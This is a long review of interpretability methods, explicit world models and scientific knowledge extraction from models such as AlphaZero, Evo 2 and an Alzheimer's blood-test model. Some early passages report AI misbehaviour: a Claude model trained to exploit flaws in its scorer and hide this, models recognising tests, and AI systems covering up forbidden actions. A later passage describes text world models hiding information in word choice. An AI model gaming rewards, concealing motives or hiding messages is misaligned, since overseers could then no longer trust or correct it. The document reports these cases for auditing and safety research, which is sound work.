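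The descriptions have led to findings that the researchers could check in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as though the user were a Russian speaker writing in English. The team therefore looked for training examples that paired a translated question with an answer left in its original language, and found some.

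The researchers also used edited descriptions to change what Claude wrote. Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, reconstructed a vector from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

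### Descriptions that sound right and are false

The verbaliser also produces false claims. Its description of the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims which recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. False claims did not become rarer with training. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true.

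These checks work because the researchers have the text that Claude was reading. When a description concerns what Claude suspected or intended, they have nothing to compare it with. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) identifies a related gap in the training. The score compares the reconstruction with one vector, not with a set of alternatives, so a description doesn't have to rule out other accounts of the same activation. "A tense exchange about a test" might lead to a good reconstruction whether Claude suspected a test or was only reading about one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the penalty for departing from the descriptions' initial style competes with the reward for accuracy. That style came from a prompt asking Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about, which may explain some of the descriptions'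 plausibility.

Anthropic's best evidence that the method finds hidden information comes from an auditing exercise. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with access to the descriptions, but not the training data, identified this motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights also contained the hidden motive. It may have recognised the situation and supplied the motive itself. The descriptions would still be useful to an auditor, but this possibility weakens the result as evidence that the motive could be read from the activation.

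The descriptions also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using such figures only for comparisons. In one evaluation, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but this suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the written text, apparently because the team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

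Activation oracles make similar mistakes, and a question that suggests an answer can make them worse. In oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10 per cent. One oracle, asked why Claude had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, made up a story about users choosing memorable brand names. Oracles can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help much, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that it does not reflect the uncertainty in the activations. The same paper describes a remedy from earlier work in which several answers are sampled and only those that mostly agree are kept. This removes inventions that vary between samples but not ones that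 the oracle repeats every time.

Natural language autoencoders also require a lot of computation. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training one took a day and a half on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. The Jacobian lens needs less computation because it uses one matrix per layer to list words for the concepts in an activation. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports an improved version that is better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. A list of words leaves less room for invention than a paragraph does, but it also conveys less, and the new version still has to filter out spurious words.

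### What laboratories now want from these tools

Two of the leading interpretability groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could solve directly, with measurable progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

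Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its text reveals less. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Tools that read one activation or one transcript at a time suit these purposes. Microscope AI requires an account of what a model has stored about its subject. Parameter decomposition comes closest to providing one, and has so far worked on a model of 67 million weights.

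Reading a model after training is the only practical option when the model already exists and was expensive to train. OpenAI estimates that sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which rules it out for the strongest models, whereas a dictionary for one layer of a small model takes half a day on one processor. Reading afterwards is also better for finding hypotheses, because it doesn't require a list of concepts and a false lead wastes only the time needed to test it.

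The agriculture ministry's network, by contrast, is small enough to train many times, so the ministry could train a sparse version, which would have fewer connections to explain. It should still train an ordinary one for comparison. If the ordinary network predicts yields noticeably better, it may have learned something about wheat that the sparse one had too few connections to learn, and the analysts would have to look for it with the tools in this section.

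## Building a separate, explicit world model

Sparse training and sparse autoencoders both leave a model's knowledge inside a neural network. Some researchers would rather put that knowledge in an explicit world model, a representation of how the environment works that people can read directly and that contains no goals. People could consult it themselves or have a separate program use it to plan.

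### Cyc and the cost of writing everything down

The oldest approach is to write the knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in Texas in 1984 to record the common sense that encyclopaedias leave out because every reader has it already. Cyc's entries are statements in a formal language, such as:

(capitalCity France Paris)

(isa Paris City)

(genls City Place)

The first means that Paris is the capital of France, the second that Paris is a city, and the third that every city is a place. General rules let the program derive statements that nobody entered:

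if (isa x A) and (genls A B), then (isa x B)

Cyc can conclude from its entries that Paris is a place. With a rule that a capital lies inside its country, it can also conclude that a person in Paris is in France. It can list the entries behind each conclusion, so someone who disagrees can find the faulty entry and correct it. By contrast, researchers had to trace two attention heads and an MLP in GPT-2 small to explain how the model reaches "Paris".

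In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it held about 25 million rules and facts and had taken over 1,000 person-years. Lenat had hoped that it would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading, but it never reached that point and still depended on people to extend it. More entries also meant more possible chains of reasoning to search, so the engineers had to write many specialised shortcuts. Much of what people know is also hard to state as rules, such as how to recognise a dog in a photograph. Cyc had some commercial and government customers, but neural networks learned from data the knowledge that its staff had tried to enter by hand.

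### Why knowledge might collect in one module

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, thinks learning could produce a structure as readable as Cyc. He argued in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) that a sufficiently capable AI would keep its knowledge of the world in a single module, separate from its goals and habits.

His example is an AI that plays chess and also argues with people. If the two tasks never overlap, it can use a separate model for each. But if an opponent argues with it during a match, the opponent's moves reveal how they think, and a heated argument may distract them from the board. The AI then does better by combining what it knows from both tasks. Using a planner gives the AI more reason to combine its knowledge, because nobody can predict which fact a plan will need.

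Many parts of the AI would have to read from this module, so Ruthenis expects its contents to follow a consistent format. Researchers who worked out the format could read the whole module at once, instead of naming features one at a time. They could then discard the rest of the AI and study the module, or train a new planner to use it. He doesn't expect an AI's goals and habits to follow a consistent format, because no other part of the AI needs to read them.

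Ruthenis acknowledged that the evidence was mixed. When researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model answered questions about the tower accordingly, but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. A unified store would have connected the two. Ruthenis suggested that researchers had not yet found the module, or that it forms only in more capable systems. Either could be true, but both make the hypothesis hard to refute.

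Even a single module might not divide the world into the categories its readers want. Ruthenis notes that someone who groups people by country gets different abstractions from someone who groups them by profession, and cannot recover "mathematician" from a list of nationalities. A commenter argues that, depending on its training, an AI might hold several rough versions of one human concept and leave others out. On this view, designers need to influence how the AI learns its world model, not just read the result.

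### Ruthenis's plan to synthesise a world model

Ruthenis's 2025 *Research Agenda* proposes a process that would take in data and output a world model in a language people can read, such as Python. Understanding the result should be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together. The process could use neural networks or any other method. Ruthenis thinks earlier symbolic systems failed because they also used symbolic methods to learn, which makes it hard to search for the right structure.

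The central idea is compression. Storing shared information only once makes a description shorter, and Ruthenis believes it also produces the kind of hierarchy people use to understand complicated things. He would measure the description's length in Python. If Python were poorly suited to describing the world, the process could define a better language, but the definition would add to the length. He expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps that a person could follow. A definition that used a neural network would be longer, because the process would have to write out every weight.

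Suppose a file contains records from four wheat fields. Each record has 10 bits about the season's weather, which is the same for all four, 5 bits about the soil, and 2 bits about the field itself. Fields 1 and 2 share a valley's soil, and fields 3 and 4 share a hill's.

Ruthenis's basic procedure takes every possible group of fields and collects the information that all members of the group share. It then removes from each group anything that a larger group containing it already holds. Four fields form 15 groups, of which seven keep any information:

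| Group | Information left | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All four fields | Weather | 10 |
| Fields 1 and 2 | Valley soil | 5 |
| Fields 3 and 4 | Hill soil | 5 |
| Each field alone (four groups) | Its own details | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Total | | 28 |

The four original records take up 68 bits. A reader can recover field 1 by combining the weather, the valley soil and field 1's own details, ignoring the hill. The reader can ask about a drier year by changing the weather once for all four fields. The lower entries may mean little alone, since they can be corrections to the entries above them. A hundred fields would form about 10³⁰ groups, so a practical method would have to guess which ones to examine.

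Some information is available only from a combination of variables. If a light is on only when two switches are in different positions, and each switch is up half the time at random, one switch alone gives no information about the light. Ruthenis adds separate entries for such combinations. But the two switches take two bits, and an entry for the light adds a third, so the description becomes longer than it needs to be. This conflicts with the method's aim of finding the shortest description, and he has only a tentative answer to it.

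### Patterns that move

Unlike the wheat fields, many things that a world model has to represent don't stay in place. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* takes its main example from the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five switched-on cells that drifts diagonally across the grid. It soon consists of entirely different cells, so the procedure for the wheat fields has no fixed set of variables to work on. A newspaper's front page poses a similar problem, because the same positions on the page refer to different events each day.

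Ruthenis's answer is to redescribe the data in different ways until a familiar pattern appears, which he calls "truesight". For the glider, this could mean moving the viewpoint along with it. Some image networks already do something similar by applying the same detector at every position in a picture. There are too many redescriptions to try them all, so the process would use what it has already recognised to estimate which are likely. For example, a dog in one frame of a video makes a dog in the next frame likely. One commenter proposed selecting the cells that have changed, which would reveal a lone glider's trail without much searching.

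In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, Ruthenis (2025) points out that the two procedures depend on each other. The process can learn what a glider is only from examples lined up in the same way, but it has to know what a glider is to line them up. It therefore also needs a way to choose and arrange its own data. Ruthenis says he has done little work on this part.

The agenda has so far produced theory but no working synthesiser. Ruthenis has estimated a 50 per cent chance of completing the theory within 2027 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2028. He thinks the worst obstacle could come after that, if running the algorithm efficiently requires a discovery on the scale of deep learning.

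### Learning programs from data

The most serious objection in the comments on Ruthenis's agenda is that it seems to require "a complete solution to program induction", or at least a revolution in it. Program induction means finding a program that generates given data. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible strings of 100 bytes, and a small change to a program can completely change what it does, so programs that are almost right give little guidance to a search. The commenter, who has published in the field, added that its researchers have used neural networks and hierarchical representations for years. He could not see what advantage Ruthenis had over them, or even over Cyc.

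Ruthenis replied that a problem's difficulty depends on the tools available. Before cars, he argued, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour might have seemed to require a revolution in horse-breeding. He would use information theory and the natural abstraction hypothesis instead of extending existing program-induction methods. The commenter asked which results he would use, and whether work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis offered to explain privately, because he did not want to publish his advantage. The car analogy shows that a new approach can make a hard problem easy, but it gives no reason to think that his will.

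A comment on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* argues that the shortest description of a world may not be a readable one. If the lowest-level laws are very simple, they and the starting conditions are enough to generate everything that follows. The shortest description of a Game of Life history could then be its rules and first grid, with no mention of gliders. The commenter suggested that constant random noise might change this. Limits on computing time might also help, since a predictor that can't simulate every cell would benefit from representing gliders. But the process would then have to balance length against speed, and the argument from compression alone would no longer be enough.

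Another commenter cited Shane Legg's theorem that predictors able to handle more complex sequences must themselves be more complex. Ruthenis answered that Wikipedia is also far too complex to hold in mind, yet people can find and understand the page they need. This is a good reply, because the theorem doesn't cover how a predictor is organised. But the reply doesn't show that a learned world model would divide into parts that people could find and understand in the same way.

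Ruthenis's main evidence that a separate world model would be readable is that people can inspect their own world models and reason about cats, trees or grammar. One critic objected that experts often can't explain their best judgements, such as a scientist's sense of which research will succeed. The critic guessed, with great uncertainty, that a readable world model from a future "GPT-10" might be only as useful as an ordinary GPT-6.

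Steven Byrnes doubted that a system without goals could decide what to learn. One could study the wrinkles in shirts forever, for example, and only someone who wants something has a reason to stop. Ruthenis would have people choose the data and combine the resulting concepts. He would also leave people out of the data where possible to reduce the risk of optimisation inside the predictor, an approach that suits biology or wheat better than economics.

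A commenter called Morpheus advised Ruthenis to work directly on the problem the world model is meant to solve, arguing that a textbook teaches genetics better than the shortest possible description would. Ruthenis replied that general methods have often overtaken specialised ones, as language models did in language processing. That history supports general learning methods, but they have mostly produced networks that nobody can read.

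### Scientist AI: hypotheses with probabilities

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, has proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain its predictions in sentences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as a world model that generates theories to explain data, together with an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), written for LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, describes the design in more detail.

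Scientist AI works with statements that are either true or false. Before training, a step called contextualisation separates what people have said from what is true. If a seed company's brochure claims that a variety resists drought, the data records that the company made the claim. The system has to estimate the probability of a separate statement, that the variety resists drought. A model that imitates text might repeat the brochure, while Scientist AI should also consider that the company wants to sell seed.

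A neural network called the Predictor estimates these probabilities. It can answer a question directly, or a second component, the Explainer, can first suggest statements that might bear on it. Suppose the ministry asks whether one field will yield less than 5 tonnes per hectare, and the Explainer suggests "Warm nights followed flowering". With invented numbers, the calculation could be:

| Statement | Its probability | Probability of a low yield in that case | Product |
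|---|---|---|---|
| Warm nights followed flowering | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| They did not | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.50 |

The ministry would get the answer, 50 per cent, and the statement behind it. The statement helps produce the answer, unlike an explanation that a language model writes afterwards. But the figures 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 still come from a neural network whose weights are as hard to read as any other's. When the Predictor answers directly, there is no intermediate statement to inspect. Someone who wanted to know everything the system had learned about wheat would have to keep asking it questions. Scientist AI therefore does more to separate knowledge from goals than to make that knowledge readable.

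To keep the Predictor from acquiring goals, developers would never train it on the consequences of its answers. Separate code would take any actions, and a guardrail would withhold an answer if the Predictor estimated that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor dangerous enough to cause harm despite the guardrail. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, and training would not encourage this. The proof measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so it does not cover hazards that the data does not reveal. It also excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes.

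The design is still incomplete. Separating claims from facts depends on contextualisation, but Bengio and colleagues specify only what this step must achieve and give no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a formal argument and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. The published work reports no forecasting results from a trained system. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

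### World models written as code

Researchers have got further with world models in the form of computer programs, at least in games. A language model observes how a game behaves and writes code that predicts what happens next. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, combine many short programs, each of which covers one regularity and assigns probabilities to the possible next states. The method raises each program's probability to the power of a learned weight and multiplies the results:

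P(next state) ∝ P₁(next state)^w₁ × P₂(next state)^w₂ × ...

Suppose a ball moving right has just hit a paddle. One program holds that balls keep going the same way, and another that they turn back after a hit. If training has given the second program twice the weight, the prediction is:

| Next direction | "Keeps going" (weight 1) | "Turns back after a hit" (weight 2) | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
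| Right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 | 0.1 |
| Left | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 | 0.9 |

Without a hit, the second program can give both directions a probability of 0.5, which leaves the decision to the first program. A person can read each program, delete it and see what changes. Piriyakulkij and colleagues learned such models from a few observations of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that planned with them could also handle levels it had not seen.

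In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which the system explores a survival game with an element of chance, has only one life, and receives no guidance from people. The system writes laws that each pair a condition with an effect, such as losing health when a zombie is near, and adjusts only the laws whose conditions hold. It outperformed a strong alternative in 16 of 23 test scenarios.

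These programs are both the account people read and the code that computes the prediction, so the account always matches how the prediction is made, though it can still be wrong about the game. The main limitation is that the programs start from a list of objects and their properties. Khan and colleagues rebuilt their game to supply such a list. Ruthenis's moving patterns are difficult because nobody has listed the objects, and wheat records don't include every cause that matters.

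A language model can also write a new program for each question. *Modeling open-world cognition as on-demand synthesis of probabilistic models* describes a system that does this and runs the program to calculate the answer. On questions about invented sports events, the system's answers were closer to people's judgements than those of the language model alone. The program for one question may be short enough to read in full, but it contains only the knowledge that the language model wrote into it. The rest of the model's knowledge about sport stays in its weights.

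*Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes using programs to train an AI that helps people supervise other systems. The AI would see some of a Python program's outputs and predict the others. Running the program gives the right answers, so the training data cannot be wrong about the program, although the program itself could still describe the world poorly.

### Why a world model in words might not stay readable

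A world model could be written in ordinary language, which can express much more than the code for a game. A commenter on *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggested building agents that keep their world model in a mixture of natural language, equations and code. Ruthenis had considered a similar design, in which a language model plans using a text world model, and expected it to fail.

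He thought the wording would drift. Suppose an AI keeps notes on wheat fields, and training rewards it for accurate forecasts. It might start to call a field "stubborn" when the soil is compacted and the wheat was sown late. A reader would recognize the word but misunderstand it. The AI might also encode information in its choice of synonyms or the order of its sentences. Something similar has already happened in the early natural language autoencoders that drifted into garbled text.

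Even if developers prevented drift, Ruthenis expected the text to grow to many terabytes. One terabyte holds about 170 billion English words, which would take a person more than 1,200 years to read without a break. He also thought that running a language model for every step of reasoning would need far more computing power than the world would have in the near future. Coding agents now routinely run long chains of such steps, so this concern seems too pessimistic. But those agents keep most of their knowledge in their weights and supplement it with written notes, so they don't show that text could hold all of an AI's knowledge.

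Code is less exposed to drift because a programming language fixes what each operation does, though not what the variables stand for. A program could use a variable called "soil_moisture" to track the farmer's skill and predict yields just as well. But a reader can at least find every line that sets or uses the variable and compare its values with measured soil moisture.

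## Extracting knowledge people lack and using it

Experts already know most of what a model that predicts well has learned, and some of the rest is false. Reading the model is therefore only the first step in learning from it. People then have to find the small part that is both new and true.

### From a feature to a finding

The ministry's analysts would begin by ablating features of the wheat network and keeping those whose removal makes predictions worse on fields outside the training data. Suppose one of these has no obvious name. The analysts would then check whether it repeats something agronomists already use. They could fit several simple formulas for yield and compare how much of the variation each explains on new fields. With invented figures:

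| Formula for yield | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Known factors | 60% |
| Known factors and the feature's activation | 64% |
| Known factors and a written rule about warm nights on dry soil | 63% |

The feature adds 4 percentage points, so it carries information that the known factors lack. The written rule adds 3, so it captures most of that information. If the rule had added nothing, the analysts could still use the feature's value, but they would have no knowledge to pass on.

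They would next derive a prediction from the rule that could turn out wrong. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes this step for a model of molecular structure. A language model proposes a biological label for a feature, and the researchers work out what else must be true if the label is right. Agronomists who learn the wheat rule should make better forecasts for new fields. Finally, someone has to confirm the rule outside the model, perhaps by warming some plots at night and leaving others alone.

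Reading the network more carefully can't replace that trial, because a model can predict well without having learned the cause. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which models accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning Newton's mechanics. They argue that interpretability research explains the model rather than the world, and that developers should encourage models to learn reusable mechanisms during training. But a model trained that way could learn a wrong mechanism, so the ministry would still need its field trial.

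### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Chess suits this procedure unusually well because the rules define the whole world that the program has to learn, and the best programs are far stronger than any person. AlphaZero, built by Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position and which moves are promising, and a search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations.

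Much of what the network contains is familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although the network had never trained on a human game. A study of a different chess model suggests that familiar concepts are harder to find in deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) recovered concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy from early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent from deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold ideas that people lack, or familiar ideas in a form the researchers' method missed.

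Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the unfamiliar ones. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, since the stronger version had presumably learned something relevant late in its training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search ranked best with weaker lines from the same search. They treated a concept as a direction v in one layer's activations, and looked for the v with the smallest total size (the sum of its entries, ignoring signs) that satisfies

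v · (activations on the best line) ≥ v · (activations on a weaker line)

at each step of the plan. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the lines differ like this:

| Step | Best line | Weaker line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

Some minimum gap is necessary, because otherwise v = (0, 0) would satisfy every condition. If the gap has to be at least 1, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives the second number no weight because it isn't needed to tell the lines apart. The method doesn't require the concept to have a name, so it can find ideas that nobody thought to look for. It can also find directions that fit one position by accident.

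Schut and colleagues searched layers 19 and 23, near the end of the network, because AlphaZero's games varied along more directions there than grandmasters' games did. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 directions and grandmasters' games along 7,857. The researchers then applied two filters.

The first was teachability. For each concept, the researchers collected more positions where the same direction separated the best line from a weaker one. They picked an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained this "student" on some of them and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Students trained on concept positions improved more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. However, they also improved more when tested on random positions,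 so the concept positions may have been better training material in general, as well as teaching a particular concept.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each v from a limited number of directions, taken either from grandmasters' games or from AlphaZero's:

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if this was positive for every number of directions they tried. The filter removed another 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. It measures novelty against the games people have played, which only partly reflect what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely get a chance to use it.

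### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied those puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

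In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so White can profitably sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
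|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four players did better afterwards, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes that fit these results have a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be unlikely to come from luck alone, but the evidence is weaker than reported, and nearly half the gain came from one player.

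The cause of the improvement is less clear. By the last round, the players had spent hours on puzzles with surprising answers, so they may have started looking for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely in players who look for hidden ideas professionally. A comparison group that studied other surprising AlphaZero moves between the two rounds could have shown whether the selected concepts caused the improvement, but all four players studied those concepts. The scores also don't measure whether anyone remembered the ideas a month later or won more games with them.

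The researchers did not tell the players what the concepts were, because nobody could state them precisely. They describe one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such descriptions oversimplify. They also mapped how the new concepts relate to named ones, and linked the concept behind the bishop puzzle to gaining space and recapturing material. This gives a player some orientation but no rule to follow. The study therefore relied on the players' ability to pick up a pattern from examples instead of a verbal explanation.

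This matters for microscope AI because the grandmasters learned by studying AlphaZero's moves, much as Go players learned from watching their programs. The researchers used the activations to choose and group the examples. That is a real contribution if the groups were better than those a coach could assemble from the positions where the two versions disagreed, but the study did not compare them. Its strongest evidence for the method is that the students trained on concept positions learned faster than those trained on random ones. The study also establishes fairly well that the best human players can, after a short period of study, learn some of the play in which AlphaZero surpasses people.

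### Known biology inside Evo 2

In science, no program can supply the right answer, so researchers have to check what they extract from a model against databases and experiments. Evo 2 is a model of DNA built by the Arc Institute and its partners. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), it was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, from organisms of every kind. The interpretability company Goodfire helped decompose the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder.

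Most of the features the partners have described correspond to known biology. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) mentions features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for sites where regulatory proteins attach to DNA, and for elements of protein structure. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* adds that the tree of life appears as a geometric shape in the activations. These rediscoveries are a useful check on the method, because Evo 2 received no labels for any of these things, but a biologist learns nothing new about genes from them.

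One feature in Evo 2 is active on prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. Evo 2's developers found that the feature was also active in some places that contained genes typical of viruses but that a standard tool had not marked as viral. If the feature were reliable, biologists could use it to find uncatalogued prophages.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance, the feature scored 0.636 and a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. geNomad, an existing tool that does not use Evo 2, scored about 0.79. A biologist looking for prophages would therefore do better to use geNomad than to look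 inside Evo 2.

Lindsey and colleagues did find some possible new prophages by scanning the genomes with several DNA models. They collected 305 regions that at least two models had flagged and that were missing from the reference list. After examining the genes in each region, they judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 possible ones. The candidates came from the models' classifications, without anyone reading a feature, and the evidence for them is this review of their genes rather than a laboratory test.

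Evo 2's laboratory successes are good evidence that it has learned something true about DNA, but they don't confirm any particular account of what is inside the model, because researchers obtained them by using its outputs. The Arc Institute reports that 16 of 285 viruses designed with the model's help could reproduce and attack the intended bacteria. In another experiment, collaborators inserted designed DNA into mouse stem cells, and the parts of it that were open to the cell's machinery closely matched the design.

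Deciding which features are new is also harder in biology than in chess. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) decomposed two models of gene activity in single cells, Geneformer and scGPT, into features. Depending on the layer and model, 29 to 59 per cent of the features matched entries in standard biological databases. The rest might reflect undiscovered biology, known biology that the databases omit, or quirks of the data and the autoencoder, so an unmatched feature needs further investigation before it can be called a discovery.

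These models also seem to contain little knowledge of causes. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov traced circuits by removing features one at a time and recording how later features changed, then compared the results with experiments that silence individual genes. The circuits predicted the direction of change correctly 56.4 per cent of the time, not much better than chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the models had learned which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. No tool for reading such a model could therefore extract a map of gene control from it.

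### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The best candidate for a new scientific finding extracted from a model concerns a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained a model called Pleiades on such fragments and on DNA from cells. With another network added on top, Pleiades could distinguish people with Alzheimer's from healthy people. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to find out how.

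Earlier research had connected Alzheimer's with methylation, the chemical tags that cells attach to DNA, so Goodfire expected methylation to be the main signal. Probes showed that Pleiades represented both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. To find out which one the diagnosis depended on, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of it, and all nine closely followed fragment length. Researchers already used fragment length in work on detecting cancer, but Goodfire found no systematic use of it for Alzheimer's.

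Goodfire then restated the idea in a form that people can read. It computed seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements for only 81 people. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 124 measurements would appear linked to the disease by chance, so Goodfire repeated the selection on 100 resampled versions of the data and kept the 11 measurements selected at least 90 times. It combined these into one score using a standard statistical formula.

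Goodfire tested the score on 25 people from a separate study and built similar scores from the measurements that earlier researchers used. The accuracy figure in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Measurements | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
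| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but with only 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to tell whether it beats methylation. The combined score did no better than chance on a set of Parkinson's patients (0.51), which is some evidence that it does not simply detect brain damage.

This result is better described as a promising hypothesis, though Goodfire later called it the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. Fragment length might differ because the disease changes how cells die, or because the patients' blood was collected or processed differently. In its original account, Goodfire described the contribution as "hypothesis triage" and said it had not shown a biological mechanism. This study alone does not justify using the score in a clinic.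 Tests in larger groups were under way when Goodfire published that account.

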